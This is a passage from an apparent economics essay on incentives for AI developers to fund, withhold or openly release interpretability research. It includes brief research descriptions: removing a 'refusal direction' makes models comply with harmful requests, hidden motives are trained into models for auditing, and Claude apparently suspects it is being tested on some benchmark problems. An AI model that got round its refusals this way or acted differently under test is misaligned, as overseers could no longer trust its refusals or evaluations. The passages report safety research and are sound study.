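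Under existing law, regulators ask more general questions. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, formally demanded information from Anthropic about privacy and about the safety and security of its products. A developer can answer many such questions with test results and records of what it did. It needs a theory of neural networks only if the regulator asks why the tests should be trusted.

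### Companies that sell interpretability

If businesses want to understand AI models, they should be willing to pay specialists to study them. Goodfire, the best-known of these specialists, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic. The funding shows that investors expect a market for this work, though one may not exist yet.

Goodfire has some customers. The Japanese company Rakuten has used its probes to spot personal information in messages to a chatbot. A probe like this takes little compute because it reads signals the model has already produced, whereas the usual alternative is to have a second model check every message. Goodfire has also worked with the Arc Institute, a research organisation, to study what a model trained on DNA has learned about biology. Arc does want understanding, but mostly of biology rather than of the model.

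Selling a service also gets around Arrow's information paradox. Rakuten can measure how many messages a probe catches without learning how Goodfire built it. A general finding about neural networks is much harder to sell this way, because the buyer has to know the finding to use it. Specialist companies therefore have the same reason as developers to focus on tools for particular jobs.

### Researchers who want this work

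The biologists in Stern's study accepted lower pay for the freedom to publish, and AI researchers who care about understanding models may accept lower pay to work on it. A company that cuts this work could also lose those researchers and their expertise. Chris Olah led interpretability research at OpenAI before he left to help found Anthropic.

Recruitment is probably the private benefit that gives AI developers the most reason to fund research on deep questions, because researchers often choose jobs for the questions they can work on. But it encourages companies to fund what researchers find exciting, which isn't always what is most valuable to know. Some researchers prefer practical work because they want to prevent harm soon. A company can also attract researchers with a small, prominent team whose papers get attention, and may have little reason to expand it.

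In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei gave Anthropic's early investment in mechanistic interpretability as evidence of its commitment to safety. He said the work had no commercial value "for the first four years", according to The Singju Post's transcript, *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. This is good evidence that a developer will fund research without a quick return. But the founders seem to have paid for it because they thought it mattered, so it is poor evidence that the market gives developers a reason to.

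They may be able to keep doing so. Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes after the share sale, so impatient shareholders can't force them to drop research that pays off slowly, though this protection depends on what the co-founders believe.

### The rocket analogy

Some people who work on AI safety have compared interpretability to the American space programme. At its peak, the programme took more than 4 percent of the federal budget, and the technology for landing on a chosen part of the Moon was similar to the technology for hitting a Soviet city. By analogy, developers may fund interpretability because it helps them build more capable models, while the researchers believe they are working on safety. The people who made this comparison meant it as a warning, because they thought faster progress was dangerous. But if the comparison holds, developers have a strong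 private reason to study their models.

The best-known example of such a benefit involves induction heads, the components that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current text. In 2022 researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo were looking for a faster alternative to the transformer. They turned what induction heads do into a simple test, found that existing alternatives failed it, and designed a new component, H3, that passed. Researchers used a similar test for Mamba, a later and more influential design.

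So interpretability has helped people design models. But Anthropic paid for much of the research on induction heads, and the researchers who used it to design H3 worked elsewhere, as Nelson and Arrow would have predicted.

Sceptics said that companies tend to neglect work whose benefits are hard to trace, so interpretability could improve models a great deal and still be underfunded. Others replied that incentives don't have to make a company short-sighted. Amazon and Facebook, for example, have made long-term investments that looked wasteful at first, because their leaders could see how they would pay off.

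There is little public evidence that interpretability has made a leading company's models much more capable, but a company that found such a gain would have good reason to keep it secret. If such gains are common, they would give companies a stronger reason to seek general findings than patching faults does, though those findings would also be among the most useful to rivals.

### Cheaper research

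AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems that work on making models behave as people intend. The study tested fixes for bad behaviour but not whether the systems could explain that behaviour.

Cheaper research doesn't end underinvestment by itself. In the square-root example, a firm that captures 40 percent of the value spends $16 million when the best amount for society is $100 million. If every experiment cost half as much, the firm would spend $32 million and do four times as much research. But the best amount would rise to $200 million, so the firm would still spend 16 percent of it. Society's net gain would double from $64 million to $128 million, and the gain it missed would also double, from $36 million to $72 million.

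Developers may do less research into the causes of faults if patching becomes cheaper but research does not. Suppose a fault costs a developer $18 million to patch, while a $15 million study of its cause would let the developer fix it for almost nothing. The developer would pay for the study. If automated researchers cut the cost of patching to $5 million, the developer would patch the fault instead. That would save it $10 million, but other developers would lose a study worth $12 million to them.

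Automated researchers could also make explanations cheaper. But fixes will probably become cheap sooner, because checking whether a model has stopped misbehaving is easier than checking whether an explanation is correct.

### A large programme with the wrong mix

Most of these private benefits come from knowledge about the developer's own models, so a company might spend a lot on that knowledge while neglecting general findings. The square-root curve shows how large this imbalance can be. Suppose the three kinds of knowledge described earlier are equally valuable, with A = 20 for each and amounts in millions of dollars, but the developer captures a different share of the value of each.

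| Kind of knowledge | Share the developer captures | Developer's spending | Best amount for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about its own models | 80% | 256 | 400 |
| Methods | 40% | 64 | 400 |
| General findings | 10% | 4 | 400 |
| Total | | 324 | 1,200 |

A developer that spent $324 million on understanding its models would be right to say that it took the work seriously, but only about 1 percent of the money would go to general findings. If it split the same budget evenly, the research would be worth $1,247 million to everyone instead of $1,040 million.

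Growth doesn't correct the developer's mix of research spending. If all three kinds of research became twice as valuable, the developer would spend four times as much on each, and general findings would still get about 1 percent of the total.

The shares in the table are guesses, and the result depends heavily on the last one. A developer that captured half the value of general findings would spend $100 million on them instead of $4 million.

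## Who can capture knowledge about closed-weight models

The share of the value a developer keeps depends on who else can get the knowledge. In most of the earlier examples, nobody owned the thing under study. Any laboratory could buy chickens and repeat Pasteur's experiment, and anyone could heat the metal in Arrow's example. But the developer of a closed-weight model controls every copy of it, so outside researchers, however well funded, can't record what its neurons do unless the developer lets them.

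### Facts about one model

Closed weights make facts about a model's internals easy to keep secret. If a developer learns how its model represents deception and says nothing, no rival or university can find out independently. Developers also have no reason to wait for someone else to do this work, because nobody else can. So spillovers to rivals give developers little reason to underinvest in studying their own models. If they still do too little of this work, the more likely causes are the race among developers and the harm that falls on outsiders.

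These facts soon lose value, though, because developers release new models often. According to release dates listed by the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and five newer models in the same line by late April 2026, about one every seven weeks. Anthropic averaged about twelve weeks between versions of Claude Opus over a similar period.

Suppose knowing a fact about a model saves its developer $1 million a week until the next model replaces it. If the replacement comes seven weeks after a study begins, a two-week study saves $5 million and a six-week study saves $1 million. A study that takes seven weeks or longer saves nothing, even if no rival ever learns the result.

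Facts about a model can stay useful after its successor is released, because customers go on using older models and a new model may inherit a lot from the last one. But the developer has to spend money checking whether an old fact still holds for the new model. So being able to keep these facts private gives a developer good reason to do quick studies of its current model and much less reason to do long ones.

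### Whether tools and findings carry over

A finding about one model is more useful to other people if it also holds in their models. Researchers have usually built new interpretability tools for each model, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether this is necessary.

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transferred tools between 11 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. One tool was a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal activity on 128 harmful requests and its average on 128 harmless ones. Adding this direction to the model's activity makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones.

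To carry a direction from one model to the other, the researchers ran the same text through both and fitted a linear formula that predicts one model's activity from the other's. They then measured recovery, which is the effect of the carried direction divided by the effect of the model's own direction. If a model's own direction makes it refuse 80 percent of harmless requests instead of none, and a carried direction makes it refuse 40 percent, recovery is 50 percent.

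| Tool | Recovery with a formula fitted on ordinary questions | Recovery after adding text like that the tool is for |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | 54% | 102% |
| Direction for picking correct answers, on the ARC test | 16% | 88% |
| Direction for picking correct answers, on the TruthfulQA test | 77% | 98% |

For refusal, adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the text was enough. Random directions recovered at most 1 percent of the effect. Model size made little difference, and a direction from a model with 1 billion weights worked about as well in a model with 70 billion as the larger model's own direction did. When the researchers fitted the formula on maths problems alone, refusal recovery fell to 2 percent, which may explain why some earlier studies found that tools did not carry over between models.

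A developer saves very little work by carrying over a refusal direction from another model, because it can build one in its own model from the same few hundred requests. Building a direction for correct answers requires questions that somebody has already marked, so carrying that direction over saves the developer the work of marking them.

More complicated tools transfer less well from small models to larger ones. In *VERS* (2026), a direction from a model with 1.7 billion weights shortened the output of models in the same family with up to 235 billion weights, and reduced the number of paragraphs expressing doubt. But a tool that describes the small model's internal activity in words transferred only partly. Its descriptions were enough to reconstruct 63 percent of the variation in the small model's activity, and only 33 to 39 percent in two larger models.

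*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder transferred from a Google model with 2 billion weights to one with 9 billion missed 21 to 42 percent of the variation in the larger model's activity, clearly more than an autoencoder trained on that model. Still, in a pair of much smaller models, starting from a transferred autoencoder cut the computing needed to train a new one by 30 to 50 percent.

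Other researchers have tried to build tools that work on many models from the start. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trained one autoencoder on four models together. On the same text, any two of the models shared about 24 of their 32 most active features, and so did a fifth model that was not used to train the autoencoder. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) uses labelled features from one open-weight model to interpret others.

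So simple tools seem to carry over very well and complicated ones partly. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further and say that findings from small open models reliably transfer to the largest proprietary ones. They use this to argue for a law requiring developers to release small models for study. But the steering experiments they cite used models with at most 8 billion weights. The later studies reach much larger models, but none includes a closed frontier model. It would be surprising if simple directions stopped carrying over to closed frontier models, but only the developers can check.

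### Who gains when tools carry over

A researcher needs the internal activity of both models on the same text to fit one of these formulas. Anthropic can run an open-weight model alongside Claude, so it can transfer tools between them. A university can't transfer tools in either direction because it can't record Claude's activity.

If Anthropic published only the list of numbers that makes up a refusal direction in Claude, a rival could not use it. If Anthropic also explained how to find the direction, the rival could quickly find one in its own model, so the spillover comes from the method.

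A closed-weight developer can therefore use tools that outsiders build on open models without sharing its own. This is good for safety if developers use the tools. It also gives a closed-weight developer a reason to wait for universities and open-weight developers to do the general research and then profit from it, as General Electric profited from the scanner that EMI invented.

### What outsiders can study

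Anyone can send questions to a closed model and read the answers, which is enough to find many of its faults and can be enough to copy some of its abilities. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how developers with little computing power train their models on the output of better ones, a practice people loosely call distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing this with Claude. One of them, MiniMax, allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges.

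In another case, researchers trained smaller models on about 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) of output from DeepSeek's R1 model. One of these, with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition test, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. The smallest scored 28.9 percent. The researchers did not need to understand how R1 works to do this. A model's interface reveals much of what the model can do and very little about how it does it, so developers have a harder time protecting capabilities than knowledge of internals.

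Interfaces can also leak a little about a model's internals. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of weights of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 in queries, though knowing that layer reveals little about how a model reaches its answers. OpenAI and Google then restricted the features that made the attack possible.

Researchers can record every neuron in an open-weight model, switch parts off and retrain the rest, but these models trail the closed ones. Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into one index, and estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind since January, up from its estimate of three months in October 2025. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

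The lag varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model 6–7 months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured a lag of 4–7 months on its own cyber tests in July, down from 6–10 months. Developers may also tune open models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the gap is almost twice what the public tests show. If that applied to Epoch's index, the lag would be closer to eight months.

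Open models that trail closed ones by four to eight months should share most of their general properties. But many researchers can't afford to study the best open models. The two largest models that Armstrong and colleagues used came out in 2024, more than two years before the study, and the researchers had to run them in compressed form. Outside research can therefore lag by years in practice. Open models can also substitute for closed ones only on general questions. Explaining how a Chinese open-weight model recognises tests doesn't show whether the newest Claude does it the same way.

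### How findings get out

Developers have trouble keeping general ideas secret even when they publish nothing. Researchers gossip, change employers and work out from public information what a rival must have done. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers followed with their own within months. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had its own version working within about two weeks. A small academic team that knew only the outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, came fairly close to matching it within seven months.

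In both cases, as with the TEA laser, a large part of the help was knowing that the thing could be done. A rival can see that o1 reasons well, but not that an interpretability team has explained something. So a developer that wants to keep such a finding to itself mainly has to worry about its own staff passing it on.

Staff are hard to keep. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally doesn't let employers stop people from joining a competitor. Someone who moves takes along general findings, methods and the tacit knowledge that a paper would leave out, but what they know about their old employer's model is mostly useless to their new employer.

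*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post by a participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, quotes a former OpenAI employee who said that breakthroughs "diffuse around informally". It suggests that this informal spread may help companies near each other and probably doesn't reach Chinese developers.

Outsiders could also steal this knowledge. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Toner (2026) listed cyber intrusions and insiders among the ways Chinese companies could acquire American developers' secrets, but warned against assuming that China's progress comes from theft alone. Someone who stole the weights would gain more than the developer's findings, since they could study the model directly.

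### Why developers hold findings back

The 2025 post uses the term "safety hoarding" for keeping important safety research private for commercial reasons, and suggests several motives:

- Business customers want reliable models, and a company that shares its techniques gives up its reputation as the safe choice.
- If the law becomes stricter, a company with private techniques can comply sooner than its rivals.
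- If a technique works but costs too much to use, publishing it invites people to ask why the company doesn't use it.
- Publishing a problem without a solution is bad publicity.
- A safety finding may also make models more capable, which would help competitors.

Safety research can also go unpublished for innocent reasons. Writing a good paper takes time, and small engineering improvements may not seem worth a paper. Some details, such as how to get around a released model's safeguards, are dangerous to publish. The post's author thinks reasons like these probably account for most unpublished safety research.

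Employees' accounts in the post differ on how much of its safety work OpenAI publishes. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked there, wrote that most of it went unpublished. He had mainly seen work on practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm. Leo Gao, who worked there, said OpenAI published most of its research on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), but added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pushback. Steven Adler, who had left, said he had met such pushback on several projects.

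An Anthropic researcher said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. Another said more recently that researchers were generally free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. All of this evidence is anecdotal and comes from a handful of people, some of them anonymous, whom the author could reach or find online. It can establish that companies keep some safety research private, but not how much, and very little of it concerns interpretability.

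Evidence from another industry suggests that the commercial motive is real. The post describes a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, who asked people at self-driving car companies why the companies rarely share crash data. Interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, although sharing it could prevent accidents and keep companies from repeatedly collecting the same data.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

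Google DeepMind is the best-documented case of an AI developer restricting publication. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company had made research harder to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes the changes as stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which the scientists said were meant to protect the company's lead. According to the 2025 post's account of the same article, DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and required authors to win over several colleagues before publishing.

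Former researchers also said that the company had held back research in which Google's models did badly and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. If they are right, the published record makes models look better than they are, which matters more than a six-month delay.

The Financial Times article didn't single out interpretability, and DeepMind has continued to publish in that field. A six-month embargo would also harm outsiders much less if it delayed a general finding, which stays useful for years, than if it delayed a fact about a current model, which could be out of date before it was published.

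More recent reports concern what staff may say after they leave. In October 2026 Andreas Kirsch, a former DeepMind research scientist, published a clause from his 2024 agreement that he said "forbids any criticism forever". Some current staff in Britain then found the same clause in their contracts. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive told staff the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has dropped the lifetime part for new employees but hasn't changed existing contracts.

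British law already cancels such clauses where they would stop a worker from reporting problems such as a danger to health and safety. But an employee told the Washington Post that the clause could still intimidate people. The clause covers criticism rather than technical secrets, but outsiders who can't examine a model depend heavily on insiders to tell them when something is wrong.

### What secrecy does to spending and use

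A developer that keeps its findings secret can capture more of their value, so it has more reason to look for them, but other people can't use them. For the general findings in the previous section's last table, the research creates a value of 2A√R, where A is 20 and amounts are in millions of dollars. Suppose the developer gets 10 percent of the possible value if it publishes, and 20 percent if it keeps the findings secret and nobody else benefits.

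| Amounts in $ millions | Developer publishes | Developer keeps findings secret |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's spending | 4 | 16 |
| Developer's profit | 4 | 16 |
| Value that anyone actually gets | 80 | 32 |
| Net gain to society | 76 | 16 |

Secrecy quadruples both the developer's research spending and its profit, but cuts the gain to society by almost four-fifths. Research budgets alone are therefore a misleading measure of whether society is better off.

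Secrecy isn't always worse for society. If p is the share the developer gets by publishing and s is the share it gets by keeping quiet, then with this curve society does better under secrecy only when:

s² > p(2 − p)

If p is 10 percent, s has to be more than about 44 percent, and if p is 40 percent, more than 80 percent. If the developer would gain nothing by publishing, it would do no research for publication, so secret research is better than none. Leaks make the trade-off less severe, because a developer whose findings leak after a year still benefits from them for a while before they help everyone else.

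Secrecy also makes companies repeat each other's work, as Arrow warned. The 2025 post suggests this duplication may have a benefit, since companies with their own safety teams may understand the techniques better and apply them more carefully. This is Cohen and Levinthal's argument about absorptive capacity. It is a reason for every developer to do some research, but not for each to start from nothing.

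Outsiders can't check a developer's findings about a closed model because they can't reproduce them. If a developer says it looked inside its newest model and found no sign of deception, other researchers can try its method on open-weight models, provided the developer has published it. Because there is evidence that simple tools carry over between models, such a test is fairly informative about the method, but it can't reveal a flaw that exists only in the closed model. In the experiment that Amodei described, the team that could only chat with the model failed to find the flaw its developers had hidden.

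This also hurts careful developers, because a company that has barely looked inside its model can make the same announcement. So secrecy makes it more profitable to find and fix faults quietly, and harder to earn anything from being trustworthy.

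## Why AI developers release interpretability tools openly

Developers keep some of their safety research private, but Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have all released interpretability tools that anyone, including their rivals, can download for free. Nelson and Arrow's argument doesn't lead us to expect this, especially when the tools were expensive to make.

### What the developers have released

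Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in 2024. It is a set of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of small open-weight models. Each one turns the model's activity at one place into a long list of features, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the activity from that list. Training minimises:

rebuilding error + λ × number of non-zero entries

The number λ sets how strongly training favours short descriptions. If λ is 0.1, an extra entry is worth keeping only if it cuts the error by more than 0.1.

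The main release of Gemma Scope has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total. The autoencoders cover every layer of two models, with about 2 billion and 9 billion weights, and a few layers of a third with 27 billion. Training them took over 20 percent of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, according to Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024). The researchers released the suite because the computing required keeps most people outside companies from training their own.

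Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 and covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. It also includes transcoders, which imitate the calculation that one part of a model performs, so that researchers can follow a chain of steps. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes the release as the largest of open interpretability tools by an AI lab, as far as the company knows. Making the tools involved storing about 110 petabytes of data.

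Anthropic mostly releases methods, which run on other companies' models. In May 2025 it published code for circuit tracing, which draws a graph of the features that led a model to its answer. Its researchers demonstrated the code on a small Google model and a small Meta model (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). People who don't want to run the code can draw graphs on the website Neuronpedia.

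In May 2026 Anthropic released natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activity in words. One copy of the model learns to write a description, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activity from the description alone. The description scores higher the more closely the rebuilt activity matches the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which investigators without access to the training data looked for a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. They found it 12 to 15 percent of the time with this tool and less than 3 percent without it. The descriptions are sometimes wrong, and producing them is expensive.

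Anthropic's Jacobian lens came out in July 2026. For each word a model knows, the lens estimates how much a small change in the model's internal activity would raise the chance of it using that word now or later. When a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" tends to rank near the top in the middle layers, before the model answers. When Anthropic's researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

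In 2024 OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, but the autoencoders it released were for GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. In November 2025 it released small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few dozen others. Researchers could then find tiny circuits that do one job, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text in Python code. OpenAI also released these circuits and code for displaying them, to make the results easier to replicate (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

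| Release | What outsiders get | Largest model covered at or soon after release |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Autoencoders | Gemma 2, 27 billion weights (some layers) |
| Circuit tracing (May 2025) | Code and a website | Gemma 2, 2 billion weights |
| Sparse models (November 2025) | Small models, circuits and code | Only the small models themselves |
| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Autoencoders and transcoders | Gemma 3, 27 billion weights |
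| Natural language autoencoders (May 2026) | Code and trained tools | Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights |
| Jacobian lens (July 2026) | Code and ready-made lenses | Llama, 70 billion weights |

Outsiders can't use any of these on the developer's own flagship model. Neuronpedia's list of models in October 2026 doesn't include Claude, Gemini or any closed GPT model. OpenAI says in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that its sparse models are much smaller than frontier models. Its researchers think they are unlikely ever to train a frontier model this way because it costs too much.

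Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders to check Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, but it has published trained versions only for open models. The part of an autoencoder that writes the descriptions is a modified copy of the model under study, so releasing one trained for Claude would mean releasing a modified copy of Claude.

### What outsiders have built

Rivals have benefited from each other's releases. Anthropic's circuit graphs for Gemma rely on transcoders that Google trained for Gemma Scope. Google later included cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic had introduced with circuit tracing, in Gemma Scope 2, though it would probably have got that idea from Anthropic's published paper even if Anthropic had released no tools.

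Others have extended the tools. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai added attention, the part of a model that moves information between words, which Anthropic's original method took as given. Researchers at Meta trained transcoders that now work with Anthropic's code. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes both projects, along with work on OpenAI's sparse model by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim, who set one weight at a time to zero and try to write a short program that predicts when that weight matters.

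Google says researchers have used the first Gemma Scope to study why models make things up, how to find secrets a model knows, and how to train safer models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 to study what further training changes inside a model.

Outsiders also find the limits of the tools. Andy Xu trained a natural language autoencoder for a model with only 1.5 billion weights. The autoencoder worked surprisingly well for simple ideas, but the staff of Neuronpedia couldn't get it to show the model planning a rhyme, one of Anthropic's main examples.

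Researchers do use the releases, but it is harder to say how much of their work depended on them, because some would otherwise have trained smaller tools or used ones that need less compute, such as linear probes.

### Why a company might give its tools away

In 2003 the economists Dietmar Harhoff, Joachim Henkel and Eric von Hippel studied what they called free revealing, when a firm gives away an invention it could have kept secret. They focused on firms that invent things for their own use. If such a firm shares its invention, others may improve it, and the firm can use the better version. One of their cases was IBM, which worked out how to wire computer chips with copper instead of aluminium. IBM needed equipment makers to build the machines for this, so it shared know-how with them even though rivals would be able to buy the same machines.

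A developer's tools for studying models fit this description, since the developer mainly uses them itself. Suppose it is deciding whether to release two of them:

| Amounts in $ millions | Tool that only finds faults | Tool that also makes models more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements by outsiders | +4 | +4 |
| Cost of preparing the release | −1 | −1 |
| Business lost to rivals who use it | −1 | −8 |
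| Net gain from releasing | +2 | −5 |

The developer releases the first tool and keeps the second. To benefit from the release, it also has to be able to use other people's improvements on its closed model. Anthropic should be able to do this with the Fudan team's work on attention, because that work is a method. A list of features labelled in Gemma is worth less to Anthropic, because it describes a different model.

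This explanation fits the tools companies have released. Its prediction about which tools they keep private is hard to test, because we don't see those tools.

A company may also give something away to raise the value of something it sells. Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* presents Gemma Scope alongside other Gemma products. Gemma is free too, but developers who build on it may rent computers from Google. In May 2026 Alibaba released Qwen-Scope, which Deng, Wang and colleagues describe as 14 groups of autoencoders for seven of its own Qwen models. This explanation doesn't fit Anthropic, because its tools run on models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, so any product they make more valuable belongs to a competitor.

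Companies may also release tools to set a standard. If researchers everywhere use a company's code, the company can use their new methods immediately. In August 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the startup Goodfire and two nonprofit groups wrote a joint post about circuit tracing, which Lin (2025) announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. These groups seem to be cooperating on a common standard more than competing to set one, perhaps because nobody yet earns much from interpretability tools.

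Releases may also help companies recruit. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the circuit-tracing release, so the company could see what they could do before hiring any of them. ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, planned to switch its exercises to Gemma Scope 2, so beginners would learn on Google's tools. Interpretability researchers may also prefer an employer that releases their work, like the biologists who took lower pay so they could publish. All this is plausible, but I know of no evidence on how many people join a company because of a release.

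The companies say they want to help the field. Anthropic released circuit tracing "so that anyone can build on our research", and Google hopes its tools will speed up work on safety. We should take this seriously, since Anthropic's founders funded interpretability for years before it had commercial value. But a company could sincerely want to help and still release only what does its business little harm. A better test of its public mission would be whether it shares something that hurts its business, such as access that lets outside researchers record what happens inside its flagship model without getting the weights.

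*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that Google DeepMind's team had already given basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority by the time it released Gemma Scope 2. The team still hoped that the tools would be useful to others. A company has less to lose by giving away a tool when it no longer expects the tool to provide an advantage. So a company can release impressive tools just as it is cutting back on the research behind them.

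### Is it promotion?

Some critics see published interpretability research partly as advertising. Moller, in *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, points to an Anthropic post about emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that has a "Try Claude" button at the top. She argues that most major results come with claims both that a mechanism exists in the model and that the company can understand and control the model and deserves the public's trust to do so. She thinks bias enters through emphasis, framing and the choice of questions, though she doesn't accuse anyone of faking results. In her view, this bias matters more because only the companies can look inside their best models.

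The usual reply is that the motive for publishing a finding doesn't affect whether it is true, and other people can check it. The Jacobian lens is a good test of this reply, because the paper that introduced it attracted headlines about consciousness. Anthropic asked an outside researcher to publicly review the paper. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, the reviewer reproduced some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. On some prompts, a comparison that supported the paper's argument in Claude gave less clear results in Qwen. The reviewer still found strong evidence that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but called the lens a crude way of reading it.

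A commenter then tested a released lens as a detector of hidden behaviour, setting the standard for success in advance. The lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a simple word-counting method, and the difference was too small to pass. *J-Space* (2026), by another outsider, describes trying the lens on a small Gemma model, where "spiders" topped the lens's list in the middle layers. The article also rejects the idea that the paper shows Claude has subjective experiences.

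The reply works well for methods and general findings, but not for facts about a closed model, which outsiders can't reproduce. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude showed signs of suspecting it was being tested on 26 percent of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark, and in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Outsiders can't check these figures, though they may well be right and they aren't flattering. Checking published results also can't reveal what a company chose not to publish. I think Moller's criticism is strongest on these two points.

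Promotion could still increase research budgets. If interpretability impresses customers and recruits, companies have more reason to pay for it, though mostly for results that make striking demonstrations.

### How much release helps

Open release lets many research groups use a tool that was made once. Suppose ten university groups each have a project worth $3 million to society. Each project costs $1 million, plus $4 million for a suite of autoencoders, so none is worth doing. If a developer releases a suite it has already made, all ten can go ahead, for a net gain to society of $20 million, and the developer spends almost nothing extra. The benefit is smaller if the models these groups most need to study are closed.

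The effect on what developers spend is much weaker. In the earlier square-root example, a developer that published its general findings captured 10 percent of their value and spent $4 million, when the best amount was $400 million. If improvements by outsiders raised its share to 15 percent, it would spend $9 million, and society's net gain would rise from $76 million to $111 million. The developer would still be spending only about 2 percent of the best amount.

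We can't tell from the size of a release whether a developer spends enough either. Gemma Scope took a lot of computing by a university's standards, about a fifth of the roughly 3 × 10^23 operations needed to train GPT-3. But that is less than a thousandth of the 10^26 operations that California's law uses to define a frontier developer.

Somebody also has to pay to keep shared tools running. Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, asks the public for donations. Neuronpedia's named supporters include Anthropic and charitable funders, but not Google or OpenAI, whose releases the site also hosts.

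## What AI developers spend on and publish about their own models

No leading developer publishes a budget for understanding its own models. Outsiders have to estimate it from company accounts, occasional statements about computing power and staff, and published papers.

### Anthropic's computing bill

Anthropic's prospectus is the most detailed account so far. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) divides the bill up as follows, estimating the last two rows:

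| Amounts in $ billions | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All computing and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

Serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of the bill, down from 44 percent a year earlier. None of these figures lists spending on safety research or interpretability separately. Anthropic calls its computing power "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

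In a September 17 analysis, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute during the week of July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI systems used about 12 percent. The safety share is close to the 5 percent that Gan assumed in the racing model described earlier.

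Six percent of $5.93 billion is about $360 million for the half-year. This estimate is very rough because it applies a percentage from one week in July to the previous six months, and because the $5.93 billion includes employees' everyday use of Claude, which may not count as research. If a third of the total was not research, the figure drops to about $240 million. Safety work also includes a lot besides interpretability, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and training them to refuse harmful requests. If interpretability got a tenth of the safety compute, which is a guess, it received between $24 million and $36 million.

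Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI reports, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If safety kept a constant share, its compute budget would quadruple every year too. The company could then truthfully say that it was spending four times as much on safety as the year before, even if critics were right that safety was getting only 6 percent.

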